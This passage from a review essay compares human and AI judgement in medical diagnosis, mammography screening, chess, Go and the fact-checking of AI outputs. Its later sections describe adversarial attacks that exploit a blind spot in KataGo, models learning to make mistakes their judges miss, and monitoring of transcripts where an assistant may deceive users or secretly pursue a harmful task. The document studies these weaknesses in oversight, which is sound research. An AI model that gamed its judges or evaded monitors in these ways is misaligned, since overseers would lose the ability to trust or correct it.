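A formula can pool diagnoses only if different names for the same condition, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", count as one answer. Zöller and colleagues therefore matched every answer to SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that gives all the names for a condition one code. Their program first tidied the text, for example by turning plurals into singulars, and looked for a term with exactly the same words. This worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, a language model converted each answer and each standard term into numbers that represent its meaning, and the program picked the closest term. On answers that the first method could match, the second method chose the same code 99.4% of the time.

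Each diagnosis $d$ then received a score from every diagnostician $j$ who had listed it:

$$S(d) = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{r_j(d)},$$

where $r_j(d)$ is the diagnosis's rank on that person's or model's list and $w_j$ is the weight of the person or model. A first choice earns the full weight, a second choice half of it and a third choice a third. The researchers set the weights on one fifth of the cases and tested them on the other four fifths. A diagnostician gained weight for each correct answer, and gained more if others in the group had got that case wrong. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one, because many of them had answered only a few cases.

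Suppose a patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. In this invented example, the model is better at diagnosis, and its judgement gets more weight.

| Diagnosis | Model (weight 1.2) | Physician (weight 0.8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | second: 0.6 | first: 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Pneumonia | first: 1.2 | not listed | 1.2 |
| Pericarditis | not listed | second: 0.4 | 0.4 |

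The model ranked pneumonia first, but the physician's correct answer moved the right diagnosis to the top of the pooled list. If the physician had wrongly put pericarditis first, pericarditis would have scored only 0.8 and pneumonia would have stayed at the top.

### Why a less accurate doctor can help

The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of all cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

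For the best model, these figures imply that the model, a physician or both had the right diagnosis in about 76% of cases, compared with 66% for the model alone. Both missed it in about 24% of cases, whereas we would expect about 17% if their errors were independent. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.3, so the errors of doctors and language models overlapped about as much as those of people and the more human-like networks did on distorted pictures.

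Adding one physician improved the results of every model, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. The best model gained least. The weakest model was worse than the average physician, but adding it to a group of physicians generally helped a little. Adding either of the two best models helped a group more than adding another physician did.

This is partly because the SNOMED CT vocabulary has more than 83,000 disorders, so two diagnosticians who are both wrong can easily be wrong in different ways. Zöller and colleagues found that a physician and a model were less likely to agree on a first choice when both were wrong than overall. Correct diagnoses therefore get points from several lists, while most wrong ones get points from only one. Models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially on wrong answers.

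The physicians' results probably understate their ability. They could enter a single diagnosis, whereas the models always gave five, so the physicians may have considered, but not listed, some of the 49% of diagnoses they missed. The platform's editors also chose cases partly for their teaching value, and may have left out routine cases and the very hardest ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper limit on what to expect in a clinic, where someone also has to gather the facts that a vignette supplies.

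### Stronger models

Expert physicians were still clearly more accurate than generative AI when Zöller and colleagues collected their answers. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (2025) pooled 83 studies of generative AI and found an average accuracy of 52.1%, 15.8 percentage points below that of expert physicians.

Later models have done better, including on the records of real patients. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* reports a comparison that used unedited emergency department records. At triage, when the hospital knew least about the patient, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases. Two physicians did so in 55.3% and 50%.

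The gap was wider on picture cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge* reports 15.4 cases that only Claude 3.7 got right for every case that only the physicians got right. Even if only the model had been right in half of all cases, only the physicians would have been right in about 3%, so choosing between the two answers could have raised the model's accuracy by no more than about 3 percentage points. The paper also reports low agreement between models and physicians (a kappa of 0.08 to 0.24) and concludes that they reason in fundamentally different ways. But kappa is bound to be low when one judge is so much more accurate than the other, as it was for people and early networks on the conflict pictures.

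Doctors still do better than AI models on some tasks. In *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, radiologists named the correct disease for 82 of 101 liver patients. DeepSeek-R1 named 69 correctly when it had the imaging findings and basic facts about the patient, and 77 when it also had the patient's history and laboratory results. The added information closed more than half of the gap.

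Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports that 21 language models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant facts, but were consistently poor at the earlier step of listing possible diagnoses to test. This is compatible with o1's success at triage because the emergency comparison counted whether o1 named the right disease. A model can do that while leaving out other diseases that a doctor ought to rule out.

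Few of these studies combined the doctors' and models' answers. *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases*, by Lam and colleagues (2025), did so using 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital and five models, of which o1 was the best. The models named the right disease more often when the researchers gave them a pooled list of diagnoses from several resident physicians (doctors still in specialist training). A single resident's list sometimes helped and sometimes made the answer worse. So doctors, at least as a group, could still improve the diagnoses of models of that generation, though 35 cases are too few to determine by how much.

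Claude 3.7, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are all well over a year old. On written cases that supply all the facts, a leading model of December 2026 probably makes even fewer errors that a physician could correct than they did. The case for adding a physician is stronger when the model lacks information or when the task is to decide what to find out next.

### Doctors who consult a model

Pooling uses a formula to produce the final answer, but doctors can also revise their own answers after seeing a model's. The residents in Lam and colleagues' study also did this with o1's lists, and their accuracy rose. Other doctors have gained much less from a model's help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those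 who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians would have scored close to 92%, much higher than they did, if they had copied GPT-4's answers. Their low score with the model therefore reflects a failure to use it rather than over-reliance, and is little evidence of whether they and the model made different errors.

How the model presents its advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians diagnosed radiology cases with different kinds of advice. Compared with no advice, a standard answer raised their accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a ranked list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either difference could have been due to chance. A ranked list may be useful as input to a formula but not much help to a doctor who still has to choose from it.

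### Replacing one of two radiologists

Breast screening programmes in much of Europe already pool independent judgements. Two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and if either sees something suspicious, colleagues discuss whether to recall the woman for more tests. An AI can replace one reader with little change to the routine. It reads the same images as the radiologist, so these programmes come close to testing capability asymmetry on real patients.

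Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI made by Lunit read every mammogram separately. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed the images, with the AI's marks visible, and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could work out what each combination of first readers would have found in the same women.

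| First readers | Mammograms flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Of the 269 cancers, the AI and at least one radiologist both flagged 227. The AI alone flagged 19, and radiologists alone flagged the other 23. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI gained those 19 cancers and lost 8 that only the second radiologist had flagged, so one radiologist and the AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists did.

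The recalls were much less balanced. The hospital recalled 855 women whom only radiologists had flagged, 23 of whom had cancer, and 87 whom only the AI had flagged, 19 of whom had cancer. This doesn't mean that the AI raised fewer false alarms, because the radiologists in the discussions dismissed about 95% of the mammograms that only the AI had flagged, compared with 70% of those that only a radiologist had. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists were more inclined to dismiss a mammogram when they knew two colleagues had seen nothing in it. Some of the women whose mammograms were dismissed may have had cancer, but nobody could tell without a biopsy.

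Whether the radiologist and the AI achieved complementary team performance depends on how we weigh missed cancers against unnecessary recalls. Compared with the AI as the only first reader, the pair found 15 more cancers and recalled 680 more healthy women. The pair did better only if missing a cancer is at least 45 times as bad as recalling someone unnecessarily. That may well be a reasonable view, but a plain error rate, which counts both mistakes equally, would favour the AI alone. Even in the "AI only" arrangement, radiologists decided which of the AI's flags to follow up.

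### Which cancers each reader misses

ScreenTrustCAD couldn't count the cancers that all three readers missed. *AI as an independent second reader* (2025), a Dutch study, was able to count such cancers because it ran an AI on 42,236 old mammograms and used four years of cancer records. There were 580 cancers: 291 found by screening, 102 interval cancers, which appear between screenings, and 187 found later.

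*Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) reports that one radiologist would have caught 46.9% of these cancers, the AI 48.6%, and the two together 60.2%. If a cancer counted as caught when either one flagged it, the overlap must have been roughly as follows.

| | Radiologist flagged | Radiologist missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 205 | 77 |
| AI missed | 67 | 231 |

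The radiologist and the AI each found many cancers that the other missed. But both missed the same 231, whereas independent errors would have produced only about 158 shared misses. Kappa on the cancers is about 0.5, so they shared more errors than people and networks usually did on distorted pictures.

Some of these shared errors come from the images. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women who later developed interval cancers. For 82 of the women, they still saw no sign of cancer.

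False alarms overlapped far less. The Dutch figures imply that the radiologist and the AI each flagged more than 900 mammograms from women without cancer, but both flagged only about 100 of the same ones. When both flagged a mammogram, roughly two thirds of the women had cancer, compared with about 8% when only one of them flagged it.

There is only weak evidence about which kinds of cancer AI and radiologists each miss. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which an AI and radiologists had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those radiologists missed. Radiologists also seemed to miss more cancers with calcium deposits, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A cancer counted as missed by radiologists if just one of several readers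 had overlooked it, so a second radiologist might have caught many of these.

A better AI won't necessarily find more of the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one program on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% before. The newer version is therefore a better replacement for a radiologist, but it is no better at catching the cancers a radiologist misses.

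### Radiologists who overrule the AI

The Dutch gain to 60.2% came with more flags, since the radiologist and the AI together flagged 2,112 mammograms, while two radiologists had recalled 1,244 after conferring. Someone has to review the extra flags, and may dismiss cancers along with the false alarms.

Two British studies of a Google program looked at both steps. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used the mammograms of 115,973 women to simulate replacing the second reader with the AI. Before any discussion, the first reader and the AI flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had flagged. On its own, the AI flagged 25% of the interval cancers.

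In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) then had 22 experienced readers decide which of 8,732 disputed or suspicious cases from two London screening centres to recall. The readers worked in pairs, as they would in a clinic. The table gives the share of cancers flagged before their decisions and the share recalled after them.

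| Cancers | Two people: before | Two people: after | Person and AI: before | Person and AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at that screening | 100.0% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Most of the AI's early warnings were lost because the readers overruled it, including on 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only later. In the end, the person and the AI detected 49.2% of all cancers and the two people detected 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

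Readers often had reason to dismiss the AI's marks. The researchers knew the exact position of the cancer in 84 of the women, and in 36 of these the AI had marked the wrong place. An expert who finds healthy tissue at a mark will dismiss it, even if there is a tumour elsewhere in the same picture. In another 24, however, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. Readers also had the women's earlier mammograms in three quarters of the 93 cases, and often said that these had changed their decision. A spot that has looked the same for years is usually less worrying than a new one, though it can still be cancer.

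Accepting every flag from the AI wouldn't have worked either. The person and the AI together wrongly flagged 11.8% of the women without cancer, and the readers' decisions reduced this to 3.2%. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a 2026 British study called GEMINI, an AI served as an extra reader after the usual ones and flagged another 1,345 mammograms. The hospital recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers. Human readers dismissed most of the flags quickly, so checking them took little extra time.

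How many women a program flags also depends on its threshold, which can go out of date. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's program alongside normal screening at two London services, it initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the threshold using older mammograms and had to raise it.

### Letting an AI decide how many radiologists read an image

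The largest randomised trial, MASAI, used AI differently. Researchers in Sweden assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results. The numbers of cancers in the table come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

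| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, a good result for a screening programme that is short of radiologists. It is less clear whether AI support prevents interval cancers, the trial's main outcome. Their rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it did show this.

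AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the extra ones would probably not have been found within two years under the usual system. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the hopeful view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next rounds of screening should help settle this.

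These extra cancers also raise the first percentage in the table, because each counts as found by screening. If AI support had found only the 11 that would otherwise have become interval cancers, the figure would have been 76.9% instead of 80.5%.

MASAI doesn't show how much of the gain came from people and AI making different mistakes. The AI's marks may have drawn attention to tumours that a radiologist would have overlooked, or a high score may have made radiologists look harder. The trial also had no group in which the AI read the mammograms alone, so it doesn't show whether radiologists and AI together did better than the AI would have alone. To separate these explanations, researchers would need one group in which the AI only assigns the readers, another in which it only marks the images, and a record of what the AI would have decided alone.

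## Playing chess and Go with and against stronger programs

The doctors and AI models were close enough in accuracy to correct some of each other's errors. Chess programs roughly matched the best players in the late 1990s and are now far stronger than any human, so the game's history shows what happens to human-AI teams as the AI improves.

### The freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played the first match between human-computer teams in León, Spain, in June 1998. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov used the program Fritz 5 and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, used ChessBase 7.0. Both could use a chess engine (a program that calculates and evaluates moves) and look up earlier games. The six-game match ended 3–3. León hosted more such events until 2002, but both players always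 had a computer, so we can't tell from the results whether a team was better than an engine alone.

The freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 were more informative, because players could use any help they liked and some engines played alone. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New England with ordinary club ratings (1685 and 1381), won the first, beating teams that included grandmasters. Two powerful Hydra chess machines didn't reach the quarter-finals there (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005).

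Cramton and Stephen describe their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They prepared openings thoroughly, knew how each of their engines tended to judge certain positions, and compared the engines' suggestions. They also tried to spot consequences that the engines missed because they lay further ahead than the engines calculated, a limitation called the horizon effect. In the decisive game, they rejected a move that almost every engine ranked first and chose one that forced their opponent to move his queen before he could advance his central pawns.

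By 2007, engines needed less human help. Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reports that the engine Rybka, playing without a human partner on 32 processors, came first in the main event of the sixth tournament. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that it came only sixth in the final, which Rybka's developer, Vasik Rajlich, won with Iweta Rajlich, an International Master.

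These results are weak evidence that people made the engines better. Each tournament had few games, and the teams differed in their computers and software as well as their human members. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses much more data, comparing 850 team performances with 849 by engines alone from the same years. It evaluates every move with Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013. Of the 100 performances with the most moves matching Stockfish's choices, 85 were by teams. But the teams' moves worsened their positions slightly more than the engines' moves did. Some of the engines had more time to calculate, which may explain part of this difference. The best teams were probably about as good as the best engines of the time, and perhaps a little better.

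### Correspondence chess since neural networks

Correspondence chess is a better place to look for a human contribution today, because players have days to think about a move and the rules allow engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, explains how he used to beat opponents who had engines. In one game, the engines of the time recommended an endgame in which White was a pawn ahead, but Black could block White's pieces and draw. Edwards found a move that led to a different endgame, which he won. The engines couldn't calculate far enough ahead to show the difference.

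Edwards says neural-network engines have almost ended such opportunities. He won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game from that final, he had a four-step plan to lure Black's pawns forward and then attack on the other side of the board. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which the rules don't allow, so he tried something else and drew.

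He still sees a small role for people. In American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he recommends choosing positions with fixed pawns and room for long manoeuvres, even if the engine rates them as exactly equal. But he warns that playing a favourite opening against the engine's advice can lose the game.

Wins have since almost disappeared. In the 33rd world championship final, 126 of 136 games were draws, the other ten were wins only because one player had died, and ten people shared the title (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). In the next final, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, all as draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Organisers are now testing a scoring system that distinguishes between draws (Nickel, 2025, *Not all draws are the same*).

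If some players were still finding important improvements on their engines' moves, we would expect them to occasionally beat players who weren't. The draws therefore suggest that people now add little or nothing, but they don't prove it, because no engine played alone in these finals for comparison. A good engine with days to calculate now seems to make almost no losing mistakes, so a human partner has almost nothing to correct.

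### When an AI is strong enough to help but not to work alone

The Bayesian model by Amin and colleagues, which showed how much overlap a pooling formula can safely ignore, also describes how a joint gain can appear and then disappear as an AI improves. The person and the AI again estimate a number. The precision of the person's evidence is $\tau_H$, that of the earlier knowledge is $\tau_0$, and the overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. As the AI improves, the precision of its evidence, $\tau_A$, rises while the other three quantities stay fixed.

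The model assumes that people neglect this overlap. They know how good the AI is, but combine its estimate with their own as if the two were based on separate evidence. With $T = \tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$, the average squared errors of the person, the AI and the person with the AI's help are

$$L_H=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H},\qquad L_{AI}=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A},\qquad L_{team}=\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}.$$

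The second term of $L_{team}$ is the cost of the overlap. The AI improves the person's estimate only if

$$\tau_A > (\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1).$$

Even a very weak AI meets this condition if the person already knows less than half of the AI's evidence. But as the AI improves, it eventually reaches a second threshold, above which its own estimate is better than the assisted person's. A joint gain exists only between the two thresholds. The table shows the thresholds for $\tau_0 = \tau_H = 1$.

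| Share of the AI's evidence the person already has | AI helps the person above this precision | AI is better alone above this precision |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% | no joint gain | no joint gain |

With an overlap of 70%, the AI has to be almost exactly as good as the person for combining their judgements to help. Amin and colleagues expect the overlap in a field to stay about the same as AI improves, as long as the AI draws on the same sources. Teams could then do best at a task for a while and later lose that advantage as the AI improves, even if the people stay the same.

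The upper threshold exists only because people neglect the overlap. Someone who allowed for it correctly would never do worse than the AI alone, and would usually do slightly better. The reason for wanting judges of similar skill was different in the study of pooled picture labels, where a second network could be more useful than a person.

Chess fits the model only loosely, because nobody has measured how much players' and engines' mistakes overlap, and choosing a move isn't the same as estimating a number. A careful correspondence player can follow the engine unless there is a good reason not to, so the player may contribute almost nothing but do no harm. A player who insists on a favourite opening is closer to what the model predicts, which is that the engine would do better alone.

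### A blind spot in Go programs

The model describes an AI's ability with a single number, but a program can be far stronger than people on average and still fail where an amateur wouldn't. This happens in Go, where players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture an opponent's connected group by occupying every empty point next to it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained another network, the attacker, solely to beat a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning. The first attacker led KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers prevented this with a simple rule, a new attacker exploited a more serious weakness.

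The opponent builds a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds the resulting ring. KataGo could save the ring at many points but doesn't. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to play much better than the best people. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

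People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make it practically unbeatable. Others have used the trick to beat several more leading Go programs.

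### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers had it begin some practice games (0.08% at first) from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the updated program.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they built a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. They then trained a new attacker against each defence.

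| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table won by capturing rings. The repairs made attacks harder to find, and defending against any one known attack was easy. But a slightly different ring was often enough to defeat the program again.

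The blind spot may still have existed in 2026. In a livestream that August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie claimed that people could beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic moves, as 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports. The article describes no games, so his claim is only weak evidence that the latest versions still have the blind spot.

Without such tricks, the programs remain much stronger than people. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, but he began the deciding game with a two-stone head start, which gave him a 99% chance of winning, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had five hours for that game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won mainly by securing territory and avoiding fights.

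### A missing concept or a gap in training?

A Go player can work out whether a ring is in danger by applying the usual rule of capture to the whole group, whatever its shape. This is a simple compositional mental model, which KataGo seems to lack. The variations that defeated the repaired programs were barely harder for people. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of the practice games in each round were against the latest attacker, but the program still didn't learn a rule that covered new rings.

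A gap in training is also part of the explanation. A program that plays only against itself may rarely see these rings, because neither side has learned to build them. Wang and colleagues found a few signals inside KataGo's network that differed clearly between a position with a ring and an almost identical one without it. Training on ring positions changed these signals, so the network could at least learn to treat some rings differently.

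KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge groups too locally to understand large rings. The vision transformer's failure counts against this explanation, because a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The vision transformer also misjudged rings on small boards.

The most plausible explanation is that self-play left a gap, and the repairs taught the network about particular rings instead of a general rule. Early language networks similarly needed many examples to use "jump" in new commands. Later networks learned such rules from more varied training, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough variety of attacks might work for Go too. The experiments show only that these repairs didn't teach the concept, so a network may still be able to learn it.

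### Errors that only an opponent brings out

Many people had used KataGo for years before Wang and colleagues found the blind spot, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited it. A person who understands rings would therefore have very few chances to correct KataGo in ordinary games. If a dangerous ring came up in one game in 10,000, a partner who always noticed it would raise KataGo's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Ruining one other game in 10,000 with a bad correction would cancel out that gain.

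The same partner would be much more useful against an opponent who knows the trick, because that opponent would try to build a ring in every game. The 97% win rate measures how often KataGo loses to such an opponent, not how often a partner would help in general. The endgame that the chess engines misjudged in Edwards's game, however, came up in normal play. Errors like that gave human-computer teams a regular advantage until better engines stopped making them.

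## Checking AI outputs for factual errors and unsafe behaviour

The network that beat KataGo found KataGo's blind spot because training rewarded it only for winning. Training an AI model to satisfy a judge can have a similar effect. Developers often have people or other models rate a model's answers, then adjust the model's weights to earn better ratings. If the judge keeps overlooking some kind of mistake, the model can learn to make it, because the mistake doesn't lower the rating and may even make an answer look better. Adding a second judge that overlooks different things would make this less likely.

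A second AI model is the cheapest way to check an AI model's output, but it tends to share the first one's errors. Goel and colleagues warn that this overlap is growing while models' mistakes are becoming harder for people to notice, so developers depend more on AI judges. People can check outputs instead, but they struggle with long or technical ones.

Three studies tested whether people and AI models can judge AI outputs better together. Rishub Jain led all three, so they aren't independent, but they used different models and tasks, and the results of the two later ones were mostly disappointing. Jain led the first at Google DeepMind and has since left to co-found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that works on this problem.

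### Fact-checking by confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority view counted as correct.

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to break a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and reach a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. They took the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence, which therefore ranged from 50% to 100%.

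Members of the public, who could also search the web, rated the same sentences. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote and 87.7% for the AI.

The researchers then used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the human majority's verdict otherwise, which left 280 sentences for people to decide. The figures for the other sentences can be calculated from the published ones.

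| Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 280 with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| 1,638 others | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The combination was right 89.3% of the time, correctly judging about 30 more sentences than the AI alone. It worked because the AI's accuracy fell much more steeply than people's on sentences where its confidence was low. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably made the gain look slightly larger, but the combination also beat the AI at a range of other thresholds.

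### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about, even though people did better than the AI on those sentences. They compared unaided raters with nine groups that each saw different parts of the AI's work. Each group had about 70 people.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
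|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Neither adding the AI's confidence nor paying raters a bonus for accuracy prevented this over-reliance. A verdict and confidence score without reasoning also misled raters, though less.

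Raters who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. One likely reason is that people who see only the source can draw their own conclusions, even when the AI has found a useful source but misinterpreted it.

The researchers also tried a simple debate, in which raters saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This neither misled nor helped the raters. There was a lot to read, and they may have ignored it.

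In a larger test with search results and quotations, the human majority was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this improvement, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. By a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Combining raters' majority votes with the AI's verdicts was 90.3% accurate when raters had no help and 90.5% accurate when they had evidence. Seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, now made individual raters less accurate on the low-confidence sentences (70.0% compared with 74.1%).

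Routing by confidence therefore kept its advantage as raters improved, but the evidence stopped helping.

### Routing across nine kinds of task

Xu and colleagues tested whether this approach would work more widely, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 420 people recruited online. Their 1,886 items came from nine sources and included expert-level science questions, factual searches and questions about long stories. Other items were transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user or secretly working on a second, harmful task. Each item received at least three human answers.

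The researchers left out one source on which GPT-5-mini was already right 98.3% of the time. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the routing rules and the other 952 to test them.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority right | 390 | 85 |
| Human majority wrong | 266 | 211 |

People were right on only 49.9% of the test items. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3% with routing, but this gain was four items, and the study was far too small to show that it was real. Routing could have added at most the 85 items, or 8.9%, that only people got right.

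### Why confidence misses the useful disagreements

A routing rule helps only if it corrects more of the AI's answers than it makes wrong. One of the best rules in the study sent people only 9 of the 85 items they could have corrected. The net gain was four items, so the rule must also have replaced about five correct answers with wrong ones. The AI's average confidence in each group of items shows why it was hard to do better.

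| Who was right | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|
| Both | 81% |
| Only the AI | 77% |
| Only people | 65% |
| Neither | 52% |

The AI was least confident about the items that neither judge got right. So a rule that sends people the low-confidence items tends to start with the ones where they can't help. Raising the threshold sends them more of the 85 items where they can help, but also more of the 266 that only the AI got right. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test answers, would have reached only 69.5%.

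Confidence is an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right. The rule should compare that with how likely a person is to be right, which depends on how hard the item is for people. In the fact-checking study, people stayed fairly accurate when the AI was unsure, so confidence was a good enough guide. Here, items that were hard for the AI were often hard for people too.

On the transcripts about deception, confidence didn't even indicate whether the AI was right. Researchers measure this by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance was close to 50%, no better than a coin toss, for all the ways of calculating confidence that Xu and colleagues tried. Recalibrating can turn a confidence of 90% into a more realistic 60%, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones with the same confidence.

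These transcripts also offered some of the largest potential gains. They made up about a fifth of the test items but a third of the items that only people got right. On the transcripts about secret harmful tasks, always picking the right judge would have raised accuracy from 57.8% to 79.7%, but routing did not improve it.

### Two answers to choose from

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the items the AI was least sure about. In the first method, GPT-5-mini gave its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and people then gave their own answer.

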